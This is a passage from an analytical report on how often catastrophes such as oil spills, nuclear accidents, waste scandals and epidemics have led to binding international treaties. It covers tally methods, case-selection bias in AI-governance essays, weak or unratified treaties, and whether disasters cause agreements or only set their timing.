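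The overall rate excludes the wars because the list of wars includes only the very deadliest and because the world wars, unlike oil spills, brought down governments and institutions. Including them would raise the rate to 18 in 87 (21%).

### How precise the figure is

The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.167 × 0.833 ÷ 78), or 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 8% to 25%.

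That interval is too narrow because the formula assumes the 78 events are independent. Events in one domain affect each other. For example, three waste scandals contributed to the same agreement, the Basel Convention. An agreement can also make the next one unnecessary, as when the ban on shooting at airliners reduced the need for new agreements after later shootdowns. And the same governments and organizations respond each time, so an obstacle that blocks one agreement tends to block the next. The disagreement between Russia and Western governments over cyber rules affected most of the eight cyber incidents, so they provide much less evidence than eight independent events would.

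A cautious alternative treats each domain as one observation. The eight domains' shares average 15%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 29%. Neither interval accounts for coding errors or faults in the event lists.

### The count under other rules

| Rule | Binding | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 13 | 78 | 17% |
| Five-year window | 10 | 78 | 13% |
| No time limit | 15 | 78 | 19% |
| Each treaty credited to one event | 11 | 78 | 14% |
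| Only new treaties count | 11 | 78 | 14% |
| Every domain weighted equally | – | – | 15% |
| Lists chosen by judgement dropped | 6 | 52 | 12% |
| Only events whose ten years are over | 12 | 58 | 21% |
| Five doubtful codes changed to binding | 18 | 78 | 23% |

If only agreements adopted within five years of a catastrophe are counted, the missing Seveso barrels, Bhopal and the Sandoz fire no longer count as having led to one. COVID-19 still does because countries amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, although the Pandemic Agreement missed the cutoff by a few months.

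Without the ten-year limit, Minamata also counts, because of the mercury convention, and so does the Asian financial crisis, because of the 2014 treaty on the region's monitoring office. A looser reading would also credit the Basel Convention to the Seveso explosion and Article 3 *bis* to the shooting down of a Libyan airliner in 1973, which would bring the total to 17 catastrophes (22%). Most of the disasters that had led to no binding agreement after ten years still had not done so decades later.

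Crediting the Basel Convention to Koko alone removes the barrels and the *Khian Sea*. Also crediting the 1978 MARPOL Protocol to the *Argo Merchant*, which is not on the main list, would remove the *Hawaiian Patriot* and lower the rate to ten in 78 (13%).

The lists for chemicals, finance and cyberattacks relied most on judgement, and excluding them gives the lowest rate in the table. The airliner list is also rather rough, but excluding it too leaves the rate at 12% (five in 42).

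The last two rows, by contrast, point to a higher share. Twenty events are less than ten years old and may still lead to a treaty. The five doubtful codes are for Three Mile Island, the 2008 financial crisis, the *Probo Koala*, MH17 and the ILOVEYOU worm, each of which has a plausible but weaker link to a binding text.

Under every rule, most catastrophes did not lead to a binding agreement, and the most common outcome was no agreement at all. The ranking of the domains is much less certain, because coding one catastrophe differently would move most of them by ten points or more.

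The overall figure of 17% also depends on how large an event must be to count. ITOPF recorded 645 tanker spills of seven tonnes or more between 1990 and 2025. Only two of them (0.3%), the *Erika* and the *Prestige*, are known to have led to binding agreements. Of the 19 attacks on airliners in a count reported by Carrier Management, one (5%), KAL 007, led to a binding agreement. The 17% is therefore a rate for very large or alarming events and shouldn't be applied to disasters in general.

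### What the famous cases suggest

*When Have Warning Shots Led to International Agreements?*, an essay in the newsletter *The Option Space*, can show how much the choice of cases matters. The directory Reletter lists the newsletter's writers as Edward Kembery and B.A. Bacigal of the Safe AI Forum. The essay's cases were chosen partly because they are often cited, so they are a reasonable sample of what people in AI governance remember.

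It has four main case studies. Under the codes used here, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 each led to a new treaty, and Three Mile Island led to soft law. So 75% of the case studies led to binding agreements, compared with 17% of the events on the full lists. If someone drew four events at random from a large pool in which one in six had led to a binding agreement, the chance that at least three of the four had done so would be about 1.6%.

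The essay also describes the outcomes of five other events.

| Event in the essay | Outcome code |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Soft law |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | New treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | New treaty |
| COVID-19, 2020 | New treaty |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | New treaty |
| SARS, 2003 | Binding amendment |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Soft law |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Soft law |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Soft law |

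Five of the nine catastrophes (56%) led to binding agreements. If the SARS revision is left out because it was not a new treaty, the share is four of nine (44%). Both shares are much higher than on the full lists.

The essay includes catastrophes that did not lead to agreements, and it concludes that AI warning shots "may not readily lead to international agreements". It calls its findings a rough map rather than a predictive model.

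The tables in the preceding sections give a second example of how the choice of cases can raise the rate. Apart from the wars, they list 22 events that are not in the main count, many of them chosen because they are well known for what followed. Fourteen of those 22 (64%) led to binding agreements. Adding all 22 to the main lists would raise the rate to 27% (27 in 100), even if every event were coded correctly.

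*Warning shots*, another piece on AI, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says such events change institutions and that we have seen this "over and over again throughout history". Its first example is Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite. But Sputnik's best-known results were American, such as the creation of NASA, and a general claim about institutions is little evidence about treaties.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes a more careful argument. It cites the Montreal Protocol to show that states have done something similar before, but notes that earlier agreements had flaws and that a treaty on AI would not be easy. Selective examples would distort an estimate of how likely such an agreement is, but one success is enough to show that it is possible.

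Collections for people studying AI governance also include failures. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an account of nuclear technology between 1943 and 1951, the period in which the Baruch Plan failed.

### What the successes had in common

The next table compares events with and without five features that an observer could have noticed fairly soon afterwards. Each cell gives the number of binding agreements and the number of events.

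| Feature | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or danger crossed a border | 11 of 56 (20%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Responsibility was clear within a year | 11 of 54 (20%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| A major power was harmed or endangered | 7 of 35 (20%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| A standing organization could make binding rules | 12 of 55 (22%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |
| The obvious rule would restrain states' own forces | 1 of 19 (5%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |

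The row on responsibility leaves out epidemics and financial crises, which rarely have one clearly responsible party. The major powers are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus Germany and Japan. The row on major powers leaves out airliners because most of them carry citizens of many countries. "Own forces" includes intelligence agencies and weapons plants.

**Harm across borders** is more closely associated with binding agreements than the table suggests. Every epidemic, shootdown, financial crisis, satellite break-up and cyber incident on the lists crossed a border in some way, so only nuclear accidents, tanker spills and chemical disasters allow a comparison. A spill counts as crossing a border if a foreign ship's oil reached a country's coast. In those three domains, eight of the 16 events that crossed a border led to a binding agreement (50%), compared with two of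 the 22 that did not cross one (9%).

Clear responsibility for a catastrophe seems closer to a requirement for a binding agreement than a cause of one. None of the eight events with hidden or disputed responsibility led to a binding agreement, but five of these were cyber incidents, which faced other obstacles. Of the 54 events with clear responsibility, 43 also led to no binding agreement.

Harm to a major power made surprisingly little difference overall. It may matter more at sea, where two of the five spills that reached a major power's coast led to binding agreements, compared with one of the other 15. Most of the catastrophes that led to agreements without harming a major power were waste scandals, in which poorer countries such as Nigeria suffered the harm and had many allies in the negotiations.

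**A standing organization** existed for every success except the euro-area treaties, whose parties could already build on the EU's institutions. The UN space committee is not counted because any of its members can block a text. Counting it would make the rates 20% and 6%. The fields without a suitable organization are mainly finance, space and cyberattacks, and powerful states may have kept them that way because they did not want binding rules. If so, their opposition partly explains both the missing organizations and the missing agreements.

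In 18 of the 19 cases where an agreement would have restrained states' own forces, no binding agreement followed. The exception was KAL 007, after which states adopted a ban on using weapons against civilian planes in flight. Five years after that attack, the American navy shot down Iran Air 655, and no new rule followed. ABS-CBN's *Civilian planes shot down* lists the two attacks together, and they look alike on most of the features compared here. They differed in who fired and who died, and also because states had already adopted the ban by the time of the second attack in 1988.

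These features tend to occur together, so the table cannot show how much each one contributes. The 16 nuclear, tanker and chemical events that crossed a border also had a clearly responsible party and a suitable organization, and none required a rule on states' own forces. Half of them led to binding agreements. Among the other 46 events outside epidemics and finance, only three did (7%).

The eight failures in the favourable group, seven tanker spills and the *Probo Koala*, all happened after states had adopted the main treaty on the subject. This suggests that a catastrophe also needs to expose a gap in existing law. Chernobyl exposed one, but The Option Space points out that Three Mile Island did not.

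### The essay's five conditions

The Option Space proposes that a warning shot is more likely to produce an agreement if five conditions are already in place:

- an established institution that can bring states together and draft a treaty;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm to several countries;
- political incentives that favour cooperation;
- a technical or legal solution that is ready to use.

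They resemble an older theory by the political scientist John Kingdon, which the essay also describes. Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide, usually for a short time, and only if somebody is ready to push for the change.

The first three conditions correspond to features in the table, and the full lists broadly support them. The essay's best argument for the first is that governments in 1986 had only weaker alternatives to the IAEA. A veto could have blocked the Security Council, the OECD excluded the Soviet Union, and the UN's disaster relief office had no expertise in technical standards. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA and knew its procedures, so it did not have to accept an invitation from a rival. Nobody can test what would have happened without the IAEA, but the 4% success rate in fields without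 a suitable organization supports the argument.

COVID-19 does not fit the second condition well. Governments still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, and according to the essay this hindered cooperation, but they still adopted two binding texts. Knowing who was responsible probably matters more for proposed rules governing that party's conduct than for those governing how everyone responds.

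The fourth condition, aligned incentives, is the hardest to test because one usually learns whether incentives were aligned by seeing whether states agreed. The essay's account of the ozone treaty is still persuasive: DuPont had profitable substitutes for the harmful chemicals, so it stopped opposing regulation, and the Reagan administration came to support a strong treaty. Whether a rule would restrain governments' own forces is a narrower question that one can answer before negotiations start. The fifth condition concerns prepared drafts and technologies, and assessing their role requires evidence about each negotiation rather than a count.

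According to the essay, giving each event a single code hides how one event can shape the response to a later one. After Three Mile Island, which is coded as soft law, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute became a model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl.

The person who judged the features already knew the outcomes, which seriously weakens all these comparisons. Anyone who knows that the Basel Convention followed Koko will tend to see the waste's journey from Italy as the important fact, even though all the injuries were in Nigeria. Under a stricter rule that requires damage in at least two countries, only five of the 38 nuclear, tanker and chemical events qualify: Chernobyl, the *Torrey Canyon*, the *Haven*, the Sandoz fire and Baia Mare. Four of the five led to binding agreements,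 compared with six of the other 33 (18%), so the pattern holds, but there are very few cases. A fairer test would have several people judge the features from descriptions that stop before any negotiations began.

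## Treaties that stayed weak, unratified or out of force

The main tally, which produces the 17% figure, counts a treaty as soon as states adopt it. The liability protocol that followed the Baia Mare cyanide spill, which only Hungary has ratified, therefore counts as much as the Basel Convention. But an adopted treaty may take effect decades late or never. It may also lack the countries that matter most, or bind them and go unused. Excluding such treaties gives a lower but arguably more useful success rate.

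### Adopted but never in force

The *Titanic* had lifeboats for only about half the people on board when it sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500. In January 1914, 13 nations meeting in London adopted the first convention on the safety of life at sea, known as SOLAS, which required lifeboat places for everyone. It also required emergency drills for crews, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified the convention. The First World War kept it from coming into force, according to IMO's *History of life-saving appliances requirements*.

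States adopted a second convention in 1929, which included the fire-safety rules of the first. It took effect in 1933, 21 years after the *Titanic* sank, according to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*. The case would still count as a success under the tally's rules, because states adopted the 1914 text within two years of the disaster. That text did have some effect, since the North Atlantic ice patrol it provided for began work anyway.

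On 9 October 1934 an assassin in Marseille killed King Alexander I of Yugoslavia and the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou. In response, the League of Nations adopted two conventions in November 1937. The main one would have required states to criminalize certain terrorist acts and to prosecute or extradite suspects, according to *The 1937 Geneva Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Terrorism*. The other provided for an international criminal court. Neither entered into force, according to Singh's survey of terrorism law. Germany and Japan had left the League before the conventions were adopted, and Italy announced its departure a month later. The rule on prosecuting or extraditing suspects reappeared in the 1970 hijacking convention.

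In May 2003, states adopted a protocol in Kyiv linked to the Baia Mare accident, in which a dam broke in Romania and cyanide flowed downstream into Hungary. The protocol would make companies liable for industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes, so that victims receive "adequate and prompt compensation" (UNECE (2003)). It needs 16 ratifications to enter into force, and war cannot explain why it has fallen short. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage* lists 24 signatories but only one party, Hungary; Romania signed but never ratified.

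Other liability agreements have had similar trouble. A 1999 liability protocol to the Basel Convention was still not in force at the end of 2024, and the 1984 protocols on oil pollution never took effect. This is probably because a liability treaty specifies who will pay, so the affected industries can estimate their costs and lobby against it. Duties to cooperate or exchange information rarely face such determined opposition.

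### Thirty-one years for hazardous cargo

In 1996 states adopted a convention on liability for hazardous and noxious substances (HNS), such as chemicals and liquefied gas. No single accident is known to have prompted it, so it is not in the tally. States had built a compensation system for oil after the *Torrey Canyon* spill, and the convention extended a similar system to other cargoes.

Too few states ratified the 1996 text. One obstacle was that governments had to report how much hazardous cargo their companies received, which is much harder than counting oil deliveries because the convention covers thousands of substances. States simplified the system in a 2010 protocol, which could enter into force only after at least 12 states had joined, including four with at least 2 million gross tons of shipping each. Together, the members also had to have received at least 40 million tonnes of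 the relevant cargo in the previous year.

Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden brought the number of states to 12 in April 2026, according to the HNS Convention (2026) website. Their reports showed 49.5 million tonnes of cargo, and on 29 May this met the last condition for entry into force. The protocol will enter into force 18 months later, on 29 November 2027, 31 years after states adopted the original convention. Article 3 *bis* took 14 years and the Ban Amendment took 24.

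The cargo threshold helps explain the delay. As with oil, companies that receive the cargo pay for damage above the shipowner's limit (Freight News, *IMO treaty on hazardous cargo takes effect in 2027*). If only a few small importers belonged, one accident could leave each with a very large bill. The threshold protects them from that, but it also gives governments nothing to gain by joining before the others. The 13 members include Finland, which joined in June, but still not the United States, China or Japan.

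### In force without the main chemical producers

The International Labour Organization's convention on major industrial accidents, which the tally lists under Bhopal, needed only two ratifications and took effect in January 1997, less than four years after its adoption (ILO's *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993)). But it had only 19 parties in 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents*. India ratified it in 2008. The United States, China, Japan and Germany have not, although EU law imposes similar duties on Germany.

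The American absence is especially important because Union Carbide was an American company, and the United States has no duty under the convention to warn importing countries about processes it has banned at home.

The number of parties can be a misleading measure of a treaty's reach, because Luxembourg counts as much as China. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, a study of environmental treaties, instead adds up the members' shares of world GDP. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country except the United States has joined, scores 0.714 out of 1. By a rough calculation, the industrial accidents convention, with 19 parties, would score about 0.12.

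Joining is also no guarantee of safety. Lebanon ratified the convention in 2005, 15 years before the Beirut explosion.

### The International Relief Union

On 28 December 1908, an earthquake destroyed Messina in southern Italy and killed 80,000 to 120,000 people (Schemper 2019, *Writing the History of “Natural” Disasters*). Historians usually trace the International Relief Union to that disaster through Giovanni Ciraolo, the head of the Italian Red Cross, who proposed a permanent system of mutual aid in 1921. States adopted its convention in 1927. The earthquake would not count here even if the tally included natural disasters, because the treaty came almost 19 years later.

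Under the plan, governments would pay into a common fund, and the union would coordinate relief and encourage research on prevention. The initial shares were only 700 Swiss francs each, and each state's quota depended on its contribution to the League (Jewish Telegraphic Agency). Britain was also hesitant, and a minister told Parliament in May 1928 that it would sign only if practically every League member accepted the scheme (Papers Past, *Relief Funds*).

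The union began in December 1932 but was almost defunct by the Second World War. Irwin (2017), in *Connected by Calamity*, attributes this to a shortage of money and to opposition from several countries, above all the United States. The Americans were already giving aid on their own terms, including more than $20 million after the Japanese earthquake of 1923. They had little reason to send it through an organization that would give other countries a say in how it was spent, and without American contributions the union had little money.

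The United Nations began another attempt in December 2024, when the General Assembly decided to negotiate a binding treaty on protecting people in disasters, based on 2016 draft articles by its International Law Commission. Under the draft, a government could not "arbitrarily" refuse outside help, but Batallas, in *When Disasters Strike, The World Still Wings It*, points out that states disagree about what "arbitrarily" means. He wants independent reviews and a way to settle disputes, and hopes for a treaty by 2027, the centenary of the Relief Union's convention. Stronger duties to accept help would address a real problem, but would also give governments that fear interference more reason not to join the treaty.

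### Depth against participation

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained this kind of trade-off in 1996. They argued that states often comply with a treaty because it requires little more than they would have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states obey most treaties and concluded that punishment was seldom necessary. Downs and his colleagues defined a treaty's "depth" as the difference between what it requires and what states would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more profitable, so it needs stronger enforcement.

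A treaty that requires moderate cuts from some countries can reduce emissions more than one that includes every country or one that requires the deepest cuts. Suppose ten countries emit equal amounts of a pollutant. The least willing would accept a cut of at most 1%, the next 2%, and so on up to 10%. A treaty that all ten would join can require only a 1% cut, which lowers their combined emissions by 1%. A treaty that requires 6% would attract only five countries but lower combined emissions by 3%. One that requires 10% would attract one country and lower combined emissions by 1%.

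The example assumes that countries do not care who else joins. But willing countries may hold back if their competitors stay out, as the EU did with the Basel rules on market risk. In 1998 Downs and his colleagues suggested starting with a small group of committed states and admitting others later, so that the first rules are not written for the least willing. Starting with a small group is harder when one absent country could cause the disaster.

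The Convention on Nuclear Safety has many member states and sets general duties. The oil spill compensation system lets states choose how many layers to join, and far fewer have joined its optional third layer than its basic fund.

Shallow treaties can still be useful. Agreeing on whom to telephone after a nuclear accident is a small commitment, but it could save lives. Countries also sometimes break treaties without meaning to cheat. Many failed to meet their duty to detect outbreaks under the 2005 International Health Regulations because they lacked laboratories and trained staff, and money would have helped them more than penalties.

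### What treaties achieve once they bind

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest study of treaty effects. The researchers searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. Only about 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to researcher Mathieu Poirier in the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*.

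Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security showed no significant effect on average. The study associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they expect few consequences for breaking them.

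Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only one of the four design features tested that was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for the post-disaster treaties in the tally, most of which rely on reporting and peer pressure. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to do better, which fits the argument about depth, but Poirier and Hoffman call the evidence on group size only suggestive.

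*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out the planned comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of countries in advance, which makes it less likely that the researchers simply searched the data for striking patterns. Their conclusion is still stronger than the evidence allows for any particular treaty. Finding no average effect does not prove there was none, and an average can hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, which almost eliminated the main ozone-destroying chemicals. That protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, so it supports the finding on enforcement.

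Another weakness of the method is that it could exaggerate the advantage of trade treaties. To combine outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, the researchers converted each result to a z-score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 has a z-score of 2. With four times as much data, the same effect would typically have a standard error of 0.5 and a z-score of 4, even though the treaty worked no better. Trade researchers often have very large datasets, which could raise their z-scores in this way.

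States choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members may have differed from the start. Scholars also disagree about what counts as an effective treaty. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of research, notes that some mean solving the original problem, while others include any change in laws or behaviour. The effects of post-disaster treaties are especially hard to measure because the disasters they address are rare. Nobody can estimate how much the Early Notification Convention has reduced the harm from nuclear accidents when there have been so few large ones to compare.

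Treaties' effects were largest around signature, much smaller at ratification, and absent at entry into force, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. This finding supports counting treaties from their adoption. Hoffman and Poirier think that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the later legal steps do. But governments may also sign after deciding to change, in which case the treaty caused less of the change.

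### Whether weak treaties grow stronger

Defenders of weak treaties reply that a modest text can be a beginning, and SOLAS is their best example. After the 1914 version failed, states adopted new versions in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974. The 1960 version extended many protections from passenger ships to cargo ships, and the 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, which has let states update it many times (IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*).

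The World Health Organization's tobacco convention gained a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which took effect in 2018. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* recounts this history but warns that treaty negotiations are expensive and can end in an unworkable text.

Weak treaties do not automatically become stronger. Switzerland could not strengthen the Convention on Nuclear Safety after Fukushima, the Relief Union declined, and the Kyiv protocol has not gained a party since 2004. SOLAS had advantages that these agreements lacked. Shipping states needed common standards for trade, further accidents exposed gaps, and IMO eventually gave states a permanent place to negotiate. A weak treaty is more likely to be strengthened if it includes an easy amendment procedure, as SOLAS now does.

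### The tally after the four tests

The 13 successes in the main tally involve 11 agreements or sets of agreements. The next table shows how long each took to enter into force. Where one event led to several agreements, the table uses the earliest one that passes the tests.

| Agreement | Event | Years to entry into force | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl | Under 1 | None under these tests |
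| Oil conventions, 1969 | Torrey Canyon | About 5.5 | None under these tests |
| MARPOL Protocol, 1978 | Hawaiian Patriot | About 5.5 | None under these tests |
| Steering rules, 1981 | Amoco Cadiz | About 3 | None under these tests |
| Article 3 *bis*, 1984 | KAL 007 | 14 | Long delay |
| Basel Convention, 1989 | Seveso barrels, Khian Sea, Koko | 3 | United States outside |
| UNECE convention, 1992 | Sandoz | 8 | None under these tests |
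| ILO convention, 1993 | Bhopal | 3.5 | Main chemical producers outside |
| Euro-area treaties, 2012 | Euro-area crisis | Under 1 | None under these tests |
| Kyiv protocol, 2003 | Baia Mare | Not in force | One party |
| Health regulations, amended 2024 | COVID-19 | About 1 | United States outside |

A stricter test counts a treaty as a failure if it has not entered into force or took more than ten years to do so, or if it is open to all states but its parties produce less than half of world GDP. Under this test, Baia Mare, KAL 007 and Bhopal no longer count as successes, leaving ten successes in 78 events (13%). Excluding KAL 007 is rather harsh, because Article 3 *bis* is now in force and most states have ratified it.

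Excluding agreements that have not been used does not clearly rule out any more of them. None of the remaining agreements is as inactive as the Relief Union was, but use is hard to measure when an agreement's success means that nothing happens.

Stricter rules have a much larger effect. Allowing only five years for entry into force would also remove the *Torrey Canyon*, the *Hawaiian Patriot* and Sandoz, leaving seven successes (9%). Keeping the ten-year limit but requiring every worldwide agreement to include the United States would instead remove COVID-19 and the three waste scandals, leaving six (8%). Only Chernobyl, the *Amoco Cadiz* and the euro-area crisis (4% of the events) would pass both stricter rules.

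## Whether disasters cause agreements or only set their date

The tracing test shows that people connected an agreement with a disaster, but not that states would have failed to reach the agreement without it. A disaster may cause an agreement that nobody was planning, bring forward one that states would have reached later anyway, or change what a planned agreement requires. If disasters mostly bring agreements forward, a disaster in a field where nobody has done any preparatory work will probably not produce an agreement.

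### What theorists expect of a shock

In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young asked why states agree on some cross-border problems and fail on others that look similar. One of his hypotheses was that a sudden shock from outside the negotiations makes success more likely. But he also credited leaders such as Hans Blix, who promoted the 1986 nuclear conventions as head of the IAEA, and pointed to the legal work that preceded those conventions.

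Young added that a shock may affect an existing agreement differently. The United States refused to ratify a 1984 extension of the treaty on northern fur seals, and many observers blamed a sharp fall in the seal population. American animal rights advocates thought the treaty could not deal with the decline.

Young and Gail Osherenko later compared five Arctic cases in *Polar Politics* (1993). States had reached agreements on fur seals, polar bears, the Svalbard archipelago and the ozone layer, but not on Arctic haze, a form of air pollution. The results did not depend on a dominant state, and several factors together explained them better than any single one. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1994) concluded that several routes lead to agreement and that looking for necessary conditions would probably be "frustrating and relatively fruitless". On this view, a disaster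 is one of many things that can push states towards agreement, and it can also hinder them. The First World War interrupted the talks on Svalbard for six years, and the 1920 arrangement was radically different from the 1914 proposals.

John Kingdon's theory gives disasters a smaller role, because it holds that policy changes only when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon studied American health and transport policy rather than treaties. He found that the three develop largely independently, and that specialists often promote a proposal for years before a suitable problem arises. A disaster can make people recognize the problem and may improve the politics, but it rarely supplies the solution. The theory therefore predicts that when nobody has a proposal ready, most disasters will not produce agreements.

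Matejova separates triggers from critical junctures, or turning points. A trigger sets off a change when conditions are already ripe, so another event would have done just as well. A turning point sends institutions down a path they would not otherwise have taken. Her examples include the Santa Barbara oil blowout of January 1969, which happened days after Richard Nixon became president. Nixon had not campaigned on the environment, but he later signed a major environmental law. It is hard to argue that the blowout only sped up plans he already had, but Americans were already worried about pollution, and another event might have had the same effect.

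The idea of a turning point is also easy to misuse. *Study of Critical Junctures* criticizes many scholars for using the term casually. It adds that histories often attribute what happened at such moments to earlier conditions, which would make the event closer to a trigger.

### Four tests

Nobody can rerun 1986 without Chernobyl, but four questions provide indirect evidence:

1. Did a draft or a similar text exist before the disaster?
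2. Did the treaty follow that text?
3. Did states adopt similar treaties without a disaster?
4. Did similar disasters fail where there was no draft?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the disaster probably did not supply the treaty's content. A yes to the third suggests that states can agree without a disaster. The fourth tests Kingdon's prediction.

### Texts that existed beforehand

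Of the 13 disasters in the main tally that led to binding agreements, four happened when a closely related text already existed.

| Event | Text available beforehand | Months from event to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | IAEA guidelines | 5 |
| Koko | Cairo Guidelines and an OECD draft | 9 |
| Hawaiian Patriot | MARPOL, 1973, not yet in force | 12 |
| Khian Sea | Cairo Guidelines and an OECD draft | 15 |
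| KAL 007 | None known | 8 |
| Euro-area crisis | None known | 27 |
| Torrey Canyon | None known | 32 |
| Baia Mare | None known | 40 |
| Amoco Cadiz | None known for the 1981 rules | 44 |
| COVID-19 | None known | 52 |
| Sandoz | None known | 64 |
| Missing Seveso barrels | None known | 70 |
| Bhopal | None known | 102 |

The median time to adoption was about 11 months when a text was available and 44 months when one was not. Time is counted from the date of the accident or, for the waste scandals, from the discovery of the barrels, the *Khian Sea*'s arrival in Haiti and the first press reports on Koko. States had adopted a protocol dealing with tankers' steering gear a month before the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground, but moving that wreck to the group with a text available would barely change either median.

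The comparison is limited because it covers only four cases, two of which concern the same treaty, and because an older text may be missing from the histories. KAL 007 is an exception, probably because ICAO had discussed the problem since the 1950s and the new article was short.

When a text already existed, negotiators built on it after the disaster instead of starting again. The Early Notification Convention copied much of the IAEA's guidelines, the Basel Convention adopted most of the Cairo Guidelines, and the 1978 MARPOL protocol kept nearly all of the original convention.

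These disasters may still have done more than change a date. The IAEA had circulated a model agreement on emergency assistance in 1967, but hardly any government had used it in almost 20 years. Without Chernobyl, it might have gone largely unused for another 20. A disaster that revives an unused text does more to bring about a treaty than one that occurs during active negotiations, even if both treaties look equally well prepared.

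In June 1987, a year before Koko became news, governments asked UNEP to hold a treaty conference in early 1989. The conference took place on schedule and adopted the Basel Convention, so the waste scandals at Koko and aboard the *Khian Sea* did not bring the convention forward. They probably had more effect on how strict the rules were and on who took part, since African governments attended in far greater numbers after the scandals.

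Nine of the 13 disasters seem to have started or revived work on an agreement. *Torrey Canyon* comes closest to Matejova's turning point. Before the wreck, IMO mainly dealt with the technical side of shipping. Afterwards it had a legal committee, which later drafted treaties on many other subjects.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought regulation for about ten years, but the United States, Canada and some Nordic countries restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. The UN Environment Programme opened treaty talks in January 1982.

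The talks soon stalled. The Americans and their allies wanted every country to ban CFC sprays, as they had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its own factories were not close to reaching, so each proposal would have required more change from the other side.

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, signed on 22 March 1985, left the dispute unresolved. It required states to cooperate on research and exchange information but set no limit on any chemical. In a separate resolution, the conference asked UNEP to continue work on a protocol to control CFCs and to call a conference to adopt it, if possible in 1987.

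In May 1985, three British scientists reported the ozone hole, a steep fall in ozone each spring over their Antarctic station. In September 1987, states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention and chose 1987 as the date for the Montreal Protocol before they knew of the ozone hole, so the hole cannot have caused the convention or set the protocol's date. It may have affected what the protocol required, which was to halve the use of CFCs. Neither of the proposals that had deadlocked the earlier talks would have done that.

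Even this is uncertain, because scientists did not yet agree on what caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators relied on global models of the atmosphere and did not discuss Antarctica. Research flights found strong evidence against CFCs only in August and September 1987, too late to affect the text of the Montreal Protocol.

Other changes had made agreement easier. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty, and UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, worked out compromises between the main blocs. Public alarm about the ozone hole may have contributed to each of these changes, but nobody has measured how much.

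The ozone hole's effect is easier to see after 1987. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also declining over populated northern countries, and DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 states agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000 and create a fund to help developing countries comply. By then they knew what had caused the hole and already had a protocol they could tighten.

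*Resilience to exogenous shocks in environmental management regimes in the Arctic* (2019) treats the ozone hole and the death of forests in Germany as shocks to arrangements that already existed. States had signed a convention on air pollution in 1979, largely because of Cold War politics. According to Levy and colleagues, the Soviet Union wanted to show a spirit of cooperation with the West. Alarm about dying forests then turned West Germany from an opponent of sulphur limits into a supporter, and in 1985 states adopted a protocol that required a 30% cut in emissions. In both cases a weak general treaty came first, and the shock helped states add numerical targets.

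### Treaties without a disaster

No disaster preceded the Antarctic Treaty of December 1959. Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and three of the claims overlapped. Scientists from 12 countries worked there together during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58, and their governments then negotiated the treaty to continue this cooperation. It bans military activity and nuclear explosions, sets the territorial claims aside, and lets each of the main parties inspect any station.

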